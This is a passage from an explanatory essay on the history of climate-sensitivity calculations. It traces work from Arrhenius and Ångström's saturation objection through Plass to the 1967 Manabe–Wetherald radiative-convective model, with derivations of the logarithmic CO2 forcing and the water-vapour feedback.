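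The remaining error comes from the single layer. Because it has only one temperature, it puts too much water vapour high up, where the real air is cold and dry, and the vapour masks most of carbon dioxide's effect. A model with many layers does not have this problem. Archer and Pierrehumbert add that if Arrhenius had put his own absorption figures into such a model, he would have found warming far above the top of the IPCC's range. His result looked reasonable because the single layer lowered it enough to offset the excess warming from his data.

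A reader in 1896 could have seen that the agreement with the ice ages proved little. Arrhenius writes that he did the full calculation because a preliminary estimate suggested that carbon dioxide could account for changes of 5 to 10 °C. When a calculation with this many adjustable steps gives the result its author hoped for, that is weak evidence that each step is right. The same would apply to any figure for the danger from AI produced by multiplying a chain of guesses. *Basic Radiation Calculations*, a 2024 essay in The Discovery of Global Warming, judges that the data were too thin and the theory too incomplete for his arithmetic to yield more than "a crude hint" of the effect on climate.

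Archer and Pierrehumbert are more generous, and they have a good case on the method. Arrhenius required energy to balance both at the surface and at the top of the atmosphere, which later researchers with much better data on the gases often failed to do. He included the feedback from water vapour, though he left out the rising air that a proper treatment needs. He also published his coefficients, formula and tables, so that others could find the weak places. By 1900 the physicist Knut Ångström was attacking the absorption figures. Critics could not have challenged Tyndall's remark that changes in these gases might explain past climates in the same way, because it contained no figures.

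### Coal and a warmer sky

Högbom brought industry into the calculation by working out that the world was burning about 500 million tons of coal a year, enough to increase the carbon dioxide in the air by roughly a thousandth. To his surprise, this was about as much as the weathering of rocks removed, and he supposed that the two cancelled out.

In a popular lecture in February 1896, Arrhenius estimated how long burning coal alone would take to double the carbon dioxide in the air. Historians report his answer differently. The American Institute of Physics gives about 3,000 years at the 1896 rate of burning, with the oceans absorbing five-sixths of what was added. Crawford gives 3,000 years without ocean uptake and 500 with it, which looks like a slip, since uptake would slow the rise. Archer and Pierrehumbert give 1,000 years. All of these figures put the doubling at least 500 years away,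 so the matter was not urgent.

In the lecture, Arrhenius put the warming at 3 to 4 °C, less than in his own table, and told his audience that it would let their descendants live "under a warmer sky and in a less harsh environment". The chemist Walther Nernst even imagined setting fire to useless coal seams to bring on the warming deliberately.

By 1908, when Arrhenius wrote about the subject in a popular book, coal burning had grown so much that he expected the rise in carbon dioxide to take a few centuries rather than millennia. It has been faster than that, with carbon dioxide up more than 40% since 1896. Better physics would not have helped him foresee this, because his mistake was to assume that people would keep burning coal at the same rate.

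## Answer the strongest objection, that absorption was already complete

In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström argued that the air already held so much carbon dioxide that adding more would change almost nothing. Physicists call a gas saturated at a given wavelength when it already absorbs all the radiation it can there. Tyndall's measurements had already hinted at saturation. If Ångström was right, doubling carbon dioxide would cause close to zero warming, not the 5 to 6 °C Arrhenius had calculated. Most experts believed some version of Ångström's argument until the 1950s.

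### Ångström's case

Ångström (1900), in *Ueber die Bedeutung des Wasserdampfes und der Kohlensäure bei der Absorption*, began with a sound criticism of Arrhenius's data, which came from Langley's measurements of moonlight. He explained that moonlight is so faint that Langley had to use a wide slit, which mixed neighbouring wavelengths. Arrhenius had therefore found carbon dioxide absorbing across most of the infrared, while direct measurements showed only three bands. Heinrich Rubens and Emil Aschkinass had measured the band that matters most for the Earth's radiation in 1898, and found it between 14 and 15.5 microns.

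A warm body radiates over a wide range of wavelengths, and a gas that blocks one band can stop only the share of radiation in that band. Ångström plotted the radiation by wavelength and concluded that even a very thick layer of carbon dioxide could absorb at most about 16% of the Earth's radiation, whereas Arrhenius's figures implied about 60%.

Ångström then needed to know how much gas it took to reach the limit. J. Koch, who worked at his institute, filled a tube 30 centimetres long with carbon dioxide at slightly more than atmospheric pressure and passed radiation from a black body at 100 °C through it. The gas absorbed about 10%. Koch then removed a third of the gas, and the absorption changed by no more than 0.4% of the total radiation. If absorption had been proportional to the amount of gas, it would have fallen below 7%. The tube held only about an eighth as much carbon dioxide as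 a column of air of the same width reaching to the top of the atmosphere, yet it seemed to absorb nearly all the radiation that any amount of the gas could.

A test with sunlight seemed to confirm this. In June 1896, at a mountain hut 3,252 metres up on Tenerife, Ångström had pointed two glass tubes at the sun, one full of air and the other full of carbon dioxide. He could have detected an extra absorption of 1.5% in the second tube, but found none. He inferred that the gas overhead had already removed the wavelengths it absorbed most strongly.

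Critics also argued that even if carbon dioxide could absorb more radiation, water vapour, which is far more abundant, would already have absorbed it. In the crude spectra of the time, water vapour's absorption completely overlapped that of carbon dioxide, according to the American Institute of Physics.

### A reply that changed few minds

Arrhenius answered with his own experiment. Because the Earth is much cooler than boiling water, he had a body at room temperature radiate towards one at −80 °C, much as the ground radiates towards the cold upper air. Arrhenius (1909), in *Die physikalischen Grundlagen der Kohlensäuretheorie der Klimaveränderungen*, recalls that absorption kept growing as he added carbon dioxide, even beyond the amount in the atmosphere, and could exceed 30%. Koch objected that a given quantity of the gas absorbs less at low pressure, and that it contributes only a tiny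 part of the air's pressure.

In 1905 Rubens and E. Ladenburg made better measurements and found that the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere absorbs about 22.5% of the Earth's radiation, and that doubling that carbon dioxide would raise the figure to nearly 25%. They attributed the earlier results to hot sources and to the rock salt plates in the path of the radiation. In 1908 Ångström himself refuted Koch's objection by showing that the absorption depends on the total pressure of the air and not on carbon dioxide's share of it, as Arrhenius (1913) reports in *Widerlegung der physikalischen Einwände gegen die Kohlensäuretheorie*.

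Arrhenius used the 1905 measurements in a new calculation and found that halving carbon dioxide would cool the ground by about 4 °C, including the effect of water vapour. He also allowed for the heat that the outermost carbon dioxide radiates to space, which he took to be small because the gas there is so cold. This was part of the full answer to the objection, but hardly anyone followed it up. Arrhenius wrote in 1913 that the dispute ought to be settled, but the geologist Emanuel Kayser still wrote in his textbooks of 1912 and 1913 that Ångström and others had shown the theory's physical assumptions to be untenable.

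### Half a century of agreement

American readers heard mainly Ångström's side. *Knut Angstrom on Atmospheric Absorption* (1901), a notice in the Monthly Weather Review, advised geologists that Arrhenius's hypothesis "evidently fails in the light of present knowledge". The American geologist T. C. Chamberlin gave up his theory of the ice ages, which was based on carbon dioxide.

Fleming, in *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climate Change*, traces the objection through the next decades. W. J. Humphreys used Ångström's results to argue that doubling or halving carbon dioxide would not change absorption. Charles Greeley Abbot insisted that water vapour was the absorber that mattered. In 1929 George Simpson wrote that scientists generally accepted that carbon dioxide had no appreciable effect on climate. He argued that its absorption band was too narrow, that the existing gas already had its full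 effect, and that water vapour dominated the same part of the spectrum. According to *The Discovery of Global Warming*, Simpson was the first to work out in detail how water vapour absorbs in different parts of the spectrum. The *Compendium of Meteorology*, a standard reference work, still gave the water vapour argument in 1951, and an official US Weather Bureau publication called it a "fatal blow".

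Scientists had other reasons for doubt. The oceans hold about fifty times as much carbon as the air, and most scientists expected them to absorb any excess. Nobody could calculate how clouds would respond. These doubts were about how much carbon dioxide would build up and how the climate would react. Saturation was the only objection that implied adding carbon dioxide would have no effect, however much was added.

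### From Hulburt to Plass

Answering the objection required following the radiation up through the atmosphere layer by layer. In 1931 E. O. Hulburt, a physicist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, did this with much better absorption data than Arrhenius had. His first calculation made the ground about 19 °C too hot. Air that hot would rise, so he included the heat that rising air carries up to about 12 kilometres, which brought the surface within 3 °C of the real average. Doubling the carbon dioxide then warmed the surface by about 4 °C, without counting the extra water vapour that warmer air would hold. Few meteorologists read the physics journal where he published, and hardly anyone noticed his result.

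Guy Stewart Callendar, an English steam engineer who studied the weather as a hobby, tried again in *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (1938). He divided the air into twelve layers and calculated how much infrared radiation each one sent down to the ground. He estimated that burning fuel had added 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide in fifty years, that about three-quarters had stayed in the air, and that it was warming the Earth by 0.003 °C a year. He calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 2 °C.

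Callendar had newer spectra, which included the effect of pressure, and he argued that carbon dioxide absorbed at some wavelengths where water vapour did not. But *The Sky is Rising!* (Archer and Pierrehumbert, 2011) describes his method as in some ways a step back from Arrhenius's, because he held the air temperature fixed and left out the extra water vapour. A critic also immediately pointed out that he had ignored rising air. *CO2, the greenhouse effect and global warming* (Anderson, Hawkins and Jones, 2016) presents a simple approximation of his model that reproduces twentieth-century warming. That is a good sign for the radiation part of his calculation, but a match found afterwards can't show that the omissions didn't matter.

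Better data came from the military, which wanted to use infrared radiation for signalling, reconnaissance and later heat-guided missiles, and so needed to know how it travels through air. During the Second World War, Walter Elsasser developed an accurate theory of infrared absorption. Laboratory work during and after the war, and data compiled for the US Air Force, showed that absorption bands that had looked solid were clusters of thin lines with gaps between them. Air Force researchers also learned how dry the upper air is.

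In 1952 Lewis Kaplan used such data to calculate that carbon dioxide's absorption lines are only weakly saturated in the upper atmosphere, so adding more of the gas would change the atmosphere's temperatures. His answer depended on the details of the lines, and he did not offer the simpler argument that added gas makes radiation escape from higher, colder air.

In 1956 Gilbert Plass, who had become interested in the problem partly by reading Callendar, used digital computers and new measurements from colleagues at Johns Hopkins University to calculate absorption through the whole depth of the atmosphere. He showed that water vapour's absorption lines did not block those of carbon dioxide. Some of the carbon dioxide band was saturated, he explained, but many weaker lines were not. In *Carbon Dioxide and the Climate*, published in American Scientist, he noted that carbon dioxide is fairly evenly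 mixed as high as anyone had measured accurately, while the amount of water vapour varies with time and place. He calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause nearly 4 °C of warming.

Plass's answer to the saturation objection lasted, but his temperature did not convince his colleagues. One critic wrote that his reasoning "appears to miss so many middle terms" that few meteorologists would trust it. Like Callendar, he had worked out the warming from the heat budget of the ground alone. The main calculations had each left out something important:

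| Calculation | Warming for a doubling | Heat carried by rising air | Extra water vapour in warmer air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius, 1896 | 5–6 °C | left out | included |
| Hulburt, 1931 | about 4 °C | included | left out |
| Callendar, 1938 | 2 °C | left out | left out |
| Plass, 1956 | nearly 4 °C | left out | left out |

None of the four calculated how clouds would change, so the similar results from Hulburt and Plass only weakly support each other. The Discovery of Global Warming calls Hulburt's agreement with Arrhenius largely a coincidence.

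### Why more gas still matters

A carbon dioxide molecule absorbs only at particular wavelengths, so its spectrum consists of lines. Collisions with other molecules, which are more frequent at higher pressure, broaden each line. Wordsworth, Seeley and Shine (2024), in *Fermi Resonance and the Quantum Mechanical Basis of Global Warming*, calculate a half-width of about 1.8 gigahertz at ground pressure, for lines about 47 gigahertz apart. At a tenth of that pressure, about 16 kilometres up, the lines are a tenth as wide, and more radiation passes between them. This is why Koch found that the same amount of gas absorbs less at low pressure.

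The band also has no sharp edges. *Part II*, a climate blog post by the physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert (raypierre, 2007), shows that at 300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, only the wavelengths from about 13.5 to 17 microns are saturated. Ångström was nearly right about that range. On either side of it, absorption weakens gradually, so adding gas makes another strip of wavelengths opaque. Some wavelengths would remain unsaturated even with 10,000 times as much carbon dioxide. But saturation in the middle of the band does keep the warming moderate. If carbon dioxide absorbed equally well at every wavelength, doubling it would warm the Earth by about 50 °C.

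The second reply to Ångström concerns the emission level, the height from which radiation at a given wavelength escapes to space. Even if the air absorbs all radiation from the ground at some wavelength, the Earth still loses heat at that wavelength from air high enough to have little carbon dioxide above it. Adding more carbon dioxide still raises the emission level into colder air.

In the equations that Wordsworth and colleagues use, the absorption between space and a given level is proportional to the concentration of carbon dioxide and to the square of the pressure at that level. One factor of pressure comes from the amount of air overhead and the other from the broadening of the absorption lines. The emission level lies where this absorption reaches a fixed value, so doubling the carbon dioxide raises that level to where the pressure is lower by a factor of √2.

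For example, radiation that used to escape from a height of 5.6 kilometres, where the air is at about 252 K, would now escape from about 8 kilometres, where it is at 236 K. The colder air emits roughly a quarter less at these wavelengths. Most other wavelengths are hardly affected, so the average emission level for all the Earth's radiation rises by only about 150 metres, but that is enough to reduce the heat loss by nearly 4 watts per square metre.

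Raising the emission level reduces heat loss only where the air gets colder with height. At the centre of the band, the emission level is already in the stratosphere, the layer above the troposphere, where the temperature stops falling, so raising it further does not reduce heat loss. Most of the effect comes from the edges of the band, where added gas moves the emission level up from near the ground through the troposphere. The unsaturated edges and the rising emission level are therefore two descriptions of much the same process.

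### Where the logarithm comes from

Arrhenius had noticed in his tables that each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same warming. The reason is the shape of the band. Its centre is at a frequency of about 20 terahertz (trillion cycles per second), which corresponds to a wavelength of 15 microns. Away from the centre, the strength of absorption σ falls roughly exponentially:

σ(ν) = σ₀ · e^(−|ν − ν₀|/w)

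Here ν is the frequency, ν₀ is the frequency at the centre, and σ₀ is the absorption strength there. The width w is about 0.37 terahertz, so absorption falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 0.37 terahertz away from the centre.

The atmosphere's total absorption at each frequency is proportional to σ(ν) and to the concentration C. Let the edge of the band, νₑ, be the frequency where the whole atmosphere is only just opaque. If K stands for the constants, then at the edge

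K · C · e^(−|νₑ − ν₀|/w) = 1, so |νₑ − ν₀| = w · ln(KC)

Doubling C moves each edge outwards by w · ln 2, or 0.26 terahertz, whatever the starting concentration, so every doubling blocks the same additional width of spectrum.

In the newly opaque strips, radiation that used to leave from the ground at 288 K now leaves from the stratosphere at about 217 K. Near this frequency an ideal radiator gives off about 13.7 watts per square metre per terahertz at 288 K and 4.5 at 217 K, a difference of 9.2. The two strips together are 0.51 terahertz wide, so a doubling reduces the Earth's heat loss by about 4.7 watts per square metre. For any change in concentration from C₀ to C, the forcing is

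ΔF = 2πw · [B(288 K) − B(217 K)] · ln(C/C₀) ≈ 6.8 · ln(C/C₀)

where B is the radiation given by Planck's law at the centre of the band, for each unit of frequency and each direction.

Detailed calculations give a smaller coefficient, 5.35, with an uncertainty of about 10%. Wordsworth and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the simplifications in this derivation, which leaves out clouds and other gases and treats the air's temperature crudely. Including clouds and water vapour would lower the coefficient, because where they are present, much of the radiation that carbon dioxide replaces comes from somewhere cooler than the ground. Replacing 288 K in the formula with 275 K, about the temperature two kilometres up, lowers the coefficient to 5.3. This does not prove the explanation, but it shows that a modest correction would be enough to close the gap.

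With the coefficient of 5.35, a doubling of carbon dioxide gives 5.35 × ln 2 = 3.7 watts per square metre. The IPCC's figure of 3.93 is slightly higher because it also includes quick adjustments in clouds, humidity and air temperature. The rise from 280 parts per million before industrialization to 415 gives 2.1 watts per square metre. At about 430, roughly the present level, the forcing is 2.3, or 62% of the forcing from a full doubling, although the concentration has risen by only 54%.

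The exponential shape of the band comes from the way the carbon dioxide molecule vibrates. Its carbon atom sits in a straight line between two oxygen atoms. The molecule can bend, at about 20 terahertz, or the two oxygen atoms can move in and out together, at about 40 terahertz. Because one frequency is almost exactly twice the other, the two motions exchange energy, like two pendulums hanging from the same string. Enrico Fermi described this resonance in 1931. It splits energy levels that would otherwise nearly coincide and creates weaker bands about 1.5 and 3.1 terahertz on either side of the main one.

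A molecule can absorb in the nearer bands only if it is already vibrating, and at 250 K only about 2% of molecules are. To absorb in the farther bands, it needs twice as much vibrational energy, and only about 2% of those vibrating molecules have it. Each equal step away from the centre therefore reduces absorption by the same factor, which makes the slope exponential. Wordsworth and colleagues calculate a w of 0.40 terahertz this way, close to the 0.37 found by fitting the measured spectrum. They still took some constants from measurement, including the strength of the resonance, which physicists first worked out from carbon dioxide's own spectrum.

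### How much the agreement was worth

raypierre recalculated Koch's experiment with modern data and found that the 10% absorption was very close to correct, but that removing a third of the gas should have changed it by about 1%, not 0.4% or less. A more careful assistant might not have changed Ångström's mind, since he would probably have dismissed 1% as well. But 0.4% of the 390 watts that each square metre of ground emits is about 1.6 watts, over 40% of the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Koch could have found the true pattern with the instruments of the day by comparing tubes between 10 centimetres and a metre long.

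Ångström's own paper gave reason to doubt that absorption was complete. He had calculated that enough carbon dioxide could absorb between 12.5% and 19% of the radiation from a source at 100 °C. The gas in Koch's tube absorbed about 10%, so by Ångström's figures between a fifth and nearly half of the possible absorption remained.

Koch's tube also had the same limitation as Tyndall's. Even a perfect measurement could not have shown how much heat leaves the top of the atmosphere, because that requires a calculation for the whole column of air.

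In 1930, experts were almost unanimous against the theory. But their agreement added little independent evidence, because Humphreys had relied on Ångström's results and later authorities repeated the same two arguments about saturation and water vapour. The measurements they relied on used a short tube, a source much hotter than the Earth and low-resolution spectra. Rubens and Ladenburg had published contrary measurements 25 years earlier. Someone who checked this evidence would have been justified in treating the question as open, but not in believing that carbon dioxide was about to warm the Earth, because Hulburt had not yet published and nobody had a reliable figure for the warming.

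## Meet all the constraints at once, as Manabe and Wetherald did in 1967

In 1963 the German meteorologist Fritz Möller tried to improve on Plass's figure for the warming and ended up doubting the whole theory. Like Plass, he balanced the energy that the ground gains and loses. When he kept the amount of water vapour in the air constant, he found that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.5 °C of warming. He then kept relative humidity constant instead, as Arrhenius had, so that warmer air held more vapour. The extra vapour warmed the ground further, which added more vapour, and his equations gave what he called "almost arbitrary temperature changes".

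According to The Discovery of Global Warming, Möller recognised that his temperatures were too high because he had left out some feedbacks. He also calculated that 1% more cloud, or 3% less water vapour, would cancel the warming from a 10% increase in carbon dioxide. He concluded that if such small changes could cancel the effect, the theory that carbon dioxide changes the climate was "very questionable".

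### Why the ground's energy budget misleads

The ground gains energy from sunlight and from infrared radiation from the air. It loses energy through radiation, evaporation and rising warm air. Möller knew that the last two could change, but like most of his predecessors he kept them constant in his calculation.

A little arithmetic shows the trouble this causes. At 288 K, the ground radiates about 5.4 more watts per square metre for each degree it warms (4σT³). But if the air warms too and takes up more vapour, it sends more radiation back down. Call this extra b, in watts per square metre per degree. If added carbon dioxide first sends down one extra watt, the ground gets back into balance after a warming of

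ΔT = 1 / (5.4 − b)

The formula gives a warming of 1 °C with b = 4.4, 5 °C with b = 5.2, and an absurd cooling of 10 °C with b = 5.5. These values of b are only illustrations, but with constant relative humidity the real value is close enough to 5.4 to make the answer unstable.

In reality the ground cannot get much hotter than the air just above it, because evaporation and rising air carry off more heat as the temperature gap widens. Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy (2022), in *Manabe’s Radiative–Convective Equilibrium*, report that the extra heat passing from ground to air when the gap widens by a degree is about ten times the extra heat the planet loses to space when ground and air both warm by a degree. The ground and the troposphere therefore have to warm more or less together.

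Heat that passes from the ground to the air is still on the planet, which can lose it only by radiating to space. The balance at the top of the atmosphere therefore determines how much the ground and air warm together. The same change can look like cooling in the ground's energy budget and warming in the planet's. Extra water vapour, for example, absorbs some sunlight before it reaches the ground, but the ground and clouds would have reflected part of that sunlight back to space. The planet as a whole therefore gains energy, and the ground warms along with the air.

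Ground and air do not warm together everywhere. In polar winters, cold ground often lies under warmer air, and little air rises. Jeevanjee and colleagues also mention that smoke from a nuclear war could absorb so much sunlight high up that air below would almost stop rising. Still, treating ground and air as a unit is a good approximation for the global average under added carbon dioxide.

### Three ingredients, for the first time in one model

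Syukuro Manabe belonged to a group that later became the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, a US government centre in Princeton. The group aimed to build computer models of the global atmosphere, and Manabe's first job was to write the part that calculated radiation. He tested it in a radiative-convective model, which represents a single column of air where heat moves by both radiation and rising air. Möller, his co-author on two papers in 1961, encouraged him to include the rising air. Manabe did not know that Hulburt had done something similar thirty years earlier.

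He built a first version with Robert Strickler in 1964 and an improved one with Richard Wetherald in 1967. Jeevanjee and colleagues argue that the 1967 model stood out because it combined three ingredients:

- Rising air ties the temperature of the ground to that of the air above, so that the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere sets both.
- The model calculates radiation by wavelength for water vapour, carbon dioxide and ozone.
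- Relative humidity stays constant as the temperature changes.

Other scientists had used each of these ingredients before, but Jeevanjee and colleagues went through the earlier papers and found none with all three. In this version of their table, the first ingredient takes up two columns, and a dash means the ingredient did not apply to that calculation.

| Calculation | Rising air limits how fast temperature falls with height | Energy balances at the top | Radiation by wavelength | Constant relative humidity |
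|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hulburt, 1931 | yes | yes | crudely | no |
| Callendar, 1938 | – | no | yes | no |
| Goody, 1949 | yes | no | yes | – |
| Plass, 1956 | – | no | yes | no |
| Möller and Manabe, 1961 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Möller, 1963 | – | no | yes | yes |
| Manabe and Strickler, 1964 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Manabe and Wetherald, 1967 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Some of these came close. The physicist Richard Goody, who was studying the upper atmosphere rather than carbon dioxide, had good radiation data and allowed for rising air. But he had no way to keep adjusting the temperatures until the energy balanced. Möller and Manabe could do that in 1961, but they left out rising air and got unrealistic temperatures in the troposphere and at the ground. Arrhenius, who is not in the table, had met the second and fourth conditions in 1896.

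### The case for constant relative humidity

Of the three ingredients, constant relative humidity looks the most like a guess. The argument for it is easiest to follow for cooling. If the air cooled and kept all its water vapour, some of it would soon exceed saturation, so the amount of vapour has to decrease. That argument does not apply directly to warming. But if vapour decreased when the climate cooled from today's average temperature and did not increase when it warmed, the present climate would be a strange exception.

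Manabe and Wetherald also had observations showing that relative humidity at each latitude and height changes only modestly between summer and winter, although temperatures and winds change a great deal. Rising air cools until its vapour condenses and falls as rain, and when the air sinks again it warms and its relative humidity drops. The pattern of rising and sinking therefore largely sets the relative humidity. The seasons are an imperfect stand-in for global warming, because one hemisphere warms while the other cools, so in 1967 the assumption that relative humidity stays constant was reasonable but unproven. The assumption does not work for the stratosphere, which gets its vapour mainly through a very cold layer above the tropics, and Manabe and Wetherald specified the amount of vapour there.

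Later three-dimensional models of the atmosphere did not need the assumption. They calculate evaporation, winds and condensation, and relative humidity stays nearly constant in them anyway. Science of Doom (2017), a blog that explains climate physics, quotes a textbook that calls this "an emergent property of the simulated climate system". Satellites later provided a test against the real atmosphere.

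### How the calculation runs

The model divides a column of average air above a patch of ground into layers, and a computer repeats the same few steps many times. Kluft, Dacie and colleagues (2019) describe the sequence in *Re-Examining the First Climate Models* for a modern version they built on the same plan.

1. Choose a starting temperature for the ground and for each layer, and set the relative humidity at each height.
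2. Calculate how much sunlight and infrared radiation each layer absorbs and emits, and so how fast radiation is warming or cooling it.
3. Step forward in time and change each layer's temperature accordingly.
4. Look for neighbouring layers between which the temperature falls by more than 6.5 °C per kilometre. Reset them to exactly 6.5, without creating or destroying any energy. Do the same between the ground and the lowest layer.
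5. Work out how much water vapour each layer now holds, given its new temperature and its unchanged relative humidity.
6. Return to step 2, and continue until the temperatures stop changing and the energy entering at the top equals the energy leaving.

Step 4 represents all the rising air in the atmosphere. Suppose two layers of equal mass lie a kilometre apart, the lower at 290 K and the upper at 281 K. The difference of 9 degrees is too large, so the model resets them to 288.75 K and 282.25 K. The difference is now 6.5 degrees and the total heat is the same, but some of it has moved upwards, as it would if warm air had risen. Manabe called this a convective adjustment, and it let him include the effect of thunderstorms without simulating them.

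For step 1, Manabe and Wetherald used a relative humidity that falls with pressure:

RH = 77% × (p/pₛ − 0.02) / 0.98

Here p is the pressure at a given height and pₛ is the pressure at the ground. Relative humidity is 77% at the ground and about 38% where the pressure has fallen by half.

Manabe set the rate of 6.5 °C per kilometre by hand to roughly match the average in the real troposphere, so a realistic fall of temperature with height there doesn't test the model. The stratosphere is a better test, because the adjustment does not reach that high and radiation alone sets the temperatures. Manabe and Strickler (1964), in *Thermal Equilibrium of the Atmosphere with a Convective Adjustment*, found that the model's temperature was constant with height in the lower stratosphere and rose in the upper stratosphere, as it does in the real atmosphere at middle latitudes.

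### What happened when they doubled carbon dioxide

To find the effect of carbon dioxide, Manabe and Wetherald let the model settle with the present amount, doubled it, let the model settle again and compared the ground temperatures. They did this with constant relative humidity and, for comparison, with a constant amount of water vapour (constant absolute humidity). These were the results:

| What stays constant | Warming with average clouds | Warming with clear skies |
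|---|---|---|
| Absolute humidity | 1.3 °C | 1.4 °C |
| Relative humidity | 2.4 °C | 2.9 °C |

*Thermal Equilibrium of the Atmosphere with a Given Distribution of Relative Humidity* (Manabe and Wetherald, 1967) gives the warming in the more realistic case as "about 2C". Manabe and Wetherald added that their model did not have the extreme sensitivity Möller had found. His arbitrary temperatures came from treating the ground separately from the air, not from his assumption about humidity, since they had made the same assumption.

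They also varied sunlight, ozone, cloudiness and stratospheric water vapour, one at a time. With constant relative humidity, the ground temperature was almost twice as sensitive to nearly everything they tried, so water vapour amplifies warming whatever causes it. Mitchell (2015), a former chief scientist of the Met Office's climate centre, lists other findings from the paper in *Prof John Mitchell*, a Carbon Brief article. More low cloud cooled the ground, while changes in high cloud could warm it. Doubling carbon dioxide also cooled the stratosphere, a prediction that scientists could later check.

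### Why water vapour roughly doubles the warming

The formula for forcing and feedback explains why the warming doubles. Without feedbacks, the 3.9 watts per square metre from doubling carbon dioxide would cause only about 1 °C of warming, because each degree sends about 3.8 more watts per square metre to space. But each degree also lets air hold about 7% more water vapour. At the wavelengths where vapour absorbs strongly, radiation escapes only from high up, where little vapour remains overhead. If relative humidity stays constant, the amount of vapour depends on the temperature, so when the air warms, the level from which this radiation escapes rises to air about as cold as before. The planet therefore sends hardly any more heat to space at these wavelengths, and nearly all of the increase has to come from the others.

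Suppose this halves the extra heat loss, from 3.8 to 1.9 watts per degree. The warming is then 3.9 / 1.9, or about 2.1 °C. One can also add it up in rounds. The first degree of warming adds enough vapour to cause another half a degree, which adds enough for another quarter, and so on:

1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 1 / (1 − ½) = 2

The rounds get smaller, so the total stays finite. In general, if each degree causes a further f degrees, the total is 1/(1 − f) times the original warming. In Möller's ground budget, f was close to 1, where a tiny change in f changes the total greatly. One half is a round number close to what the 1967 results imply (0.46 with clouds and 0.53 without), so this example explains the model's result but does not independently confirm it.

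Water vapour also magnifies other feedbacks. Suppose melting snow and ice, which expose darker ground, add a tenth of a degree for each degree of warming. Alone, this feedback would raise the total from 1 to about 1.1 °C. With water vapour, it raises f from 0.5 to 0.6 and the total from 2 to 2.5 °C. Jeevanjee and colleagues point out that a climate sensitivity near 4 °C would be far less likely without the water vapour feedback.

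### Errors that offset each other again

The clear-sky result of 2.9 °C is very close to today's best estimate of 3 °C, partly by luck, because two faults offset each other, much as Arrhenius's had. Manabe's radiation code contained errors that made the warming too large, and he corrected them in 1971. The model also left out feedbacks from clouds and from melting snow and ice, which would probably have increased the warming.

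But these faults were much smaller than Arrhenius's eightfold error in absorption. Kluft and colleagues repeated the 1967 experiments with modern radiation code and clear skies. They got 1.34 °C with constant absolute humidity, compared with 1.36 °C in 1967. They got 2.65 °C with constant relative humidity, compared with 2.92 °C in 1967, a difference of 9%.

Kluft and colleagues then replaced the fixed 6.5 °C per kilometre with a more realistic rule for the tropics. Rising moist air cools more slowly when it is warmer, because more vapour condenses and releases heat. The upper troposphere therefore warms more than the ground and radiates more to space. This feedback reduced the warming to 2.09 °C, close to the 1.95 °C that Manabe and Wetherald published in 1975.

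Even with that agreement, the models' intermediate figures differ. Kluft and colleagues' model has a forcing of 4.7 watts per square metre, well above the usual 3.7, but it also loses more heat per degree of warming than earlier models did, so the two differences largely cancel. A match between two models' final figures is therefore better evidence when their intermediate figures match too.

### Checks by other models

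A single column has no winds, seasons or oceans. In 1975 Manabe and Wetherald published the first study of doubled carbon dioxide in a three-dimensional model, which is in effect many columns exchanging air. This let them test whether anything missing from the single column would overturn its result.

Four years later the US National Academy of Sciences asked a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney to compare the available models. The Charney report put the climate sensitivity at 3 °C, give or take 1.5. It found that the one-column models gave only about 20% less warming than the best three-dimensional ones. The panel called the response of clouds one of the "weakest links" in the calculations.

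The Discovery of Global Warming seems a little generous in describing the different kinds of model as "an almost independent check on one another". Modellers often took the radiation and convection schemes from one-column models directly into three-dimensional ones, so an error in a shared scheme would have affected both. The three-dimensional models did independently test whether winds and a realistic water cycle would upset the constant relative humidity, and these did not upset it.

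Estimates also agreed less when modellers handled clouds differently. *Re-examining classical climate models* (Kluft, Dacie and colleagues, 2017) mentions a one-column model from 1981 that gave as little as 0.79 °C, depending on how it treated clouds. Still, the spread was narrowing. *Surface temperature sensitivity to increased atmospheric CO2*, a 1981 paper in Nature, gives a range of 1 to 10 °C for the early estimates, while a 1984 review of the simple models reported 1.3 to 3.2 °C.

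### Critics who found almost no warming

In 1979, the year of the Charney report, Reginald Newell and Thomas Dopplick argued that the models might exaggerate the warming about tenfold. They were right that the predictions depended heavily on water vapour. They based their own, lower estimate on a simple energy balance for the tropics.

Sherwood Idso, a scientist at the US Water Conservation Laboratory in Arizona, joined them in 1980 with what he called natural experiments. He compared the Earth with an airless Earth, and the tropics with the Arctic. The differences in energy were large, but the temperatures differed by only a few tens of degrees. He calculated how much warming each watt seemed to cause, and concluded that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about a tenth of a degree.

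The climate modeller Stephen Schneider and others replied that these results came from "various violations of the first law of thermodynamics", the law that energy cannot appear or disappear. Newell and Dopplick had ignored the heat that winds and oceans carry from the tropics towards the poles, among other things. Idso's method did not conserve energy. He rejected this criticism, and the dispute lasted years and sometimes became personal.

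The ground budget used earlier shows how easily a calculation can come out this low. If the air's temperature and moisture stay fixed while the ground warms, b is zero, and one extra watt warms the ground by only 1/5.4, or about 0.2 °C. So the incomplete budget that gave Möller almost any temperature can also give almost no warming. Trained scientists using correct radiation laws got both kinds of result. Anyone who could follow the energy through the whole system could find the mistake without deciding which scientists to trust.

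### Why the range is still wide

The IPCC's likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C is narrower than the Charney report's 1.5 to 4.5 °C, but the best estimate has not changed. Models differ by more than the IPCC range. Cai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits*, put the general spread of estimates at about 2 to 5 °C, with several recent models above 5 °C.

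Some of the disagreement comes from the radiation calculations. The physics is well understood, but calculating every absorption line for every column at every moment would take far too much computing time, so modellers use shortcuts. A 1993 survey traced much of the variation between models to these shortcuts, and in 2018 an expert called the lack of progress since then "disconcerting".

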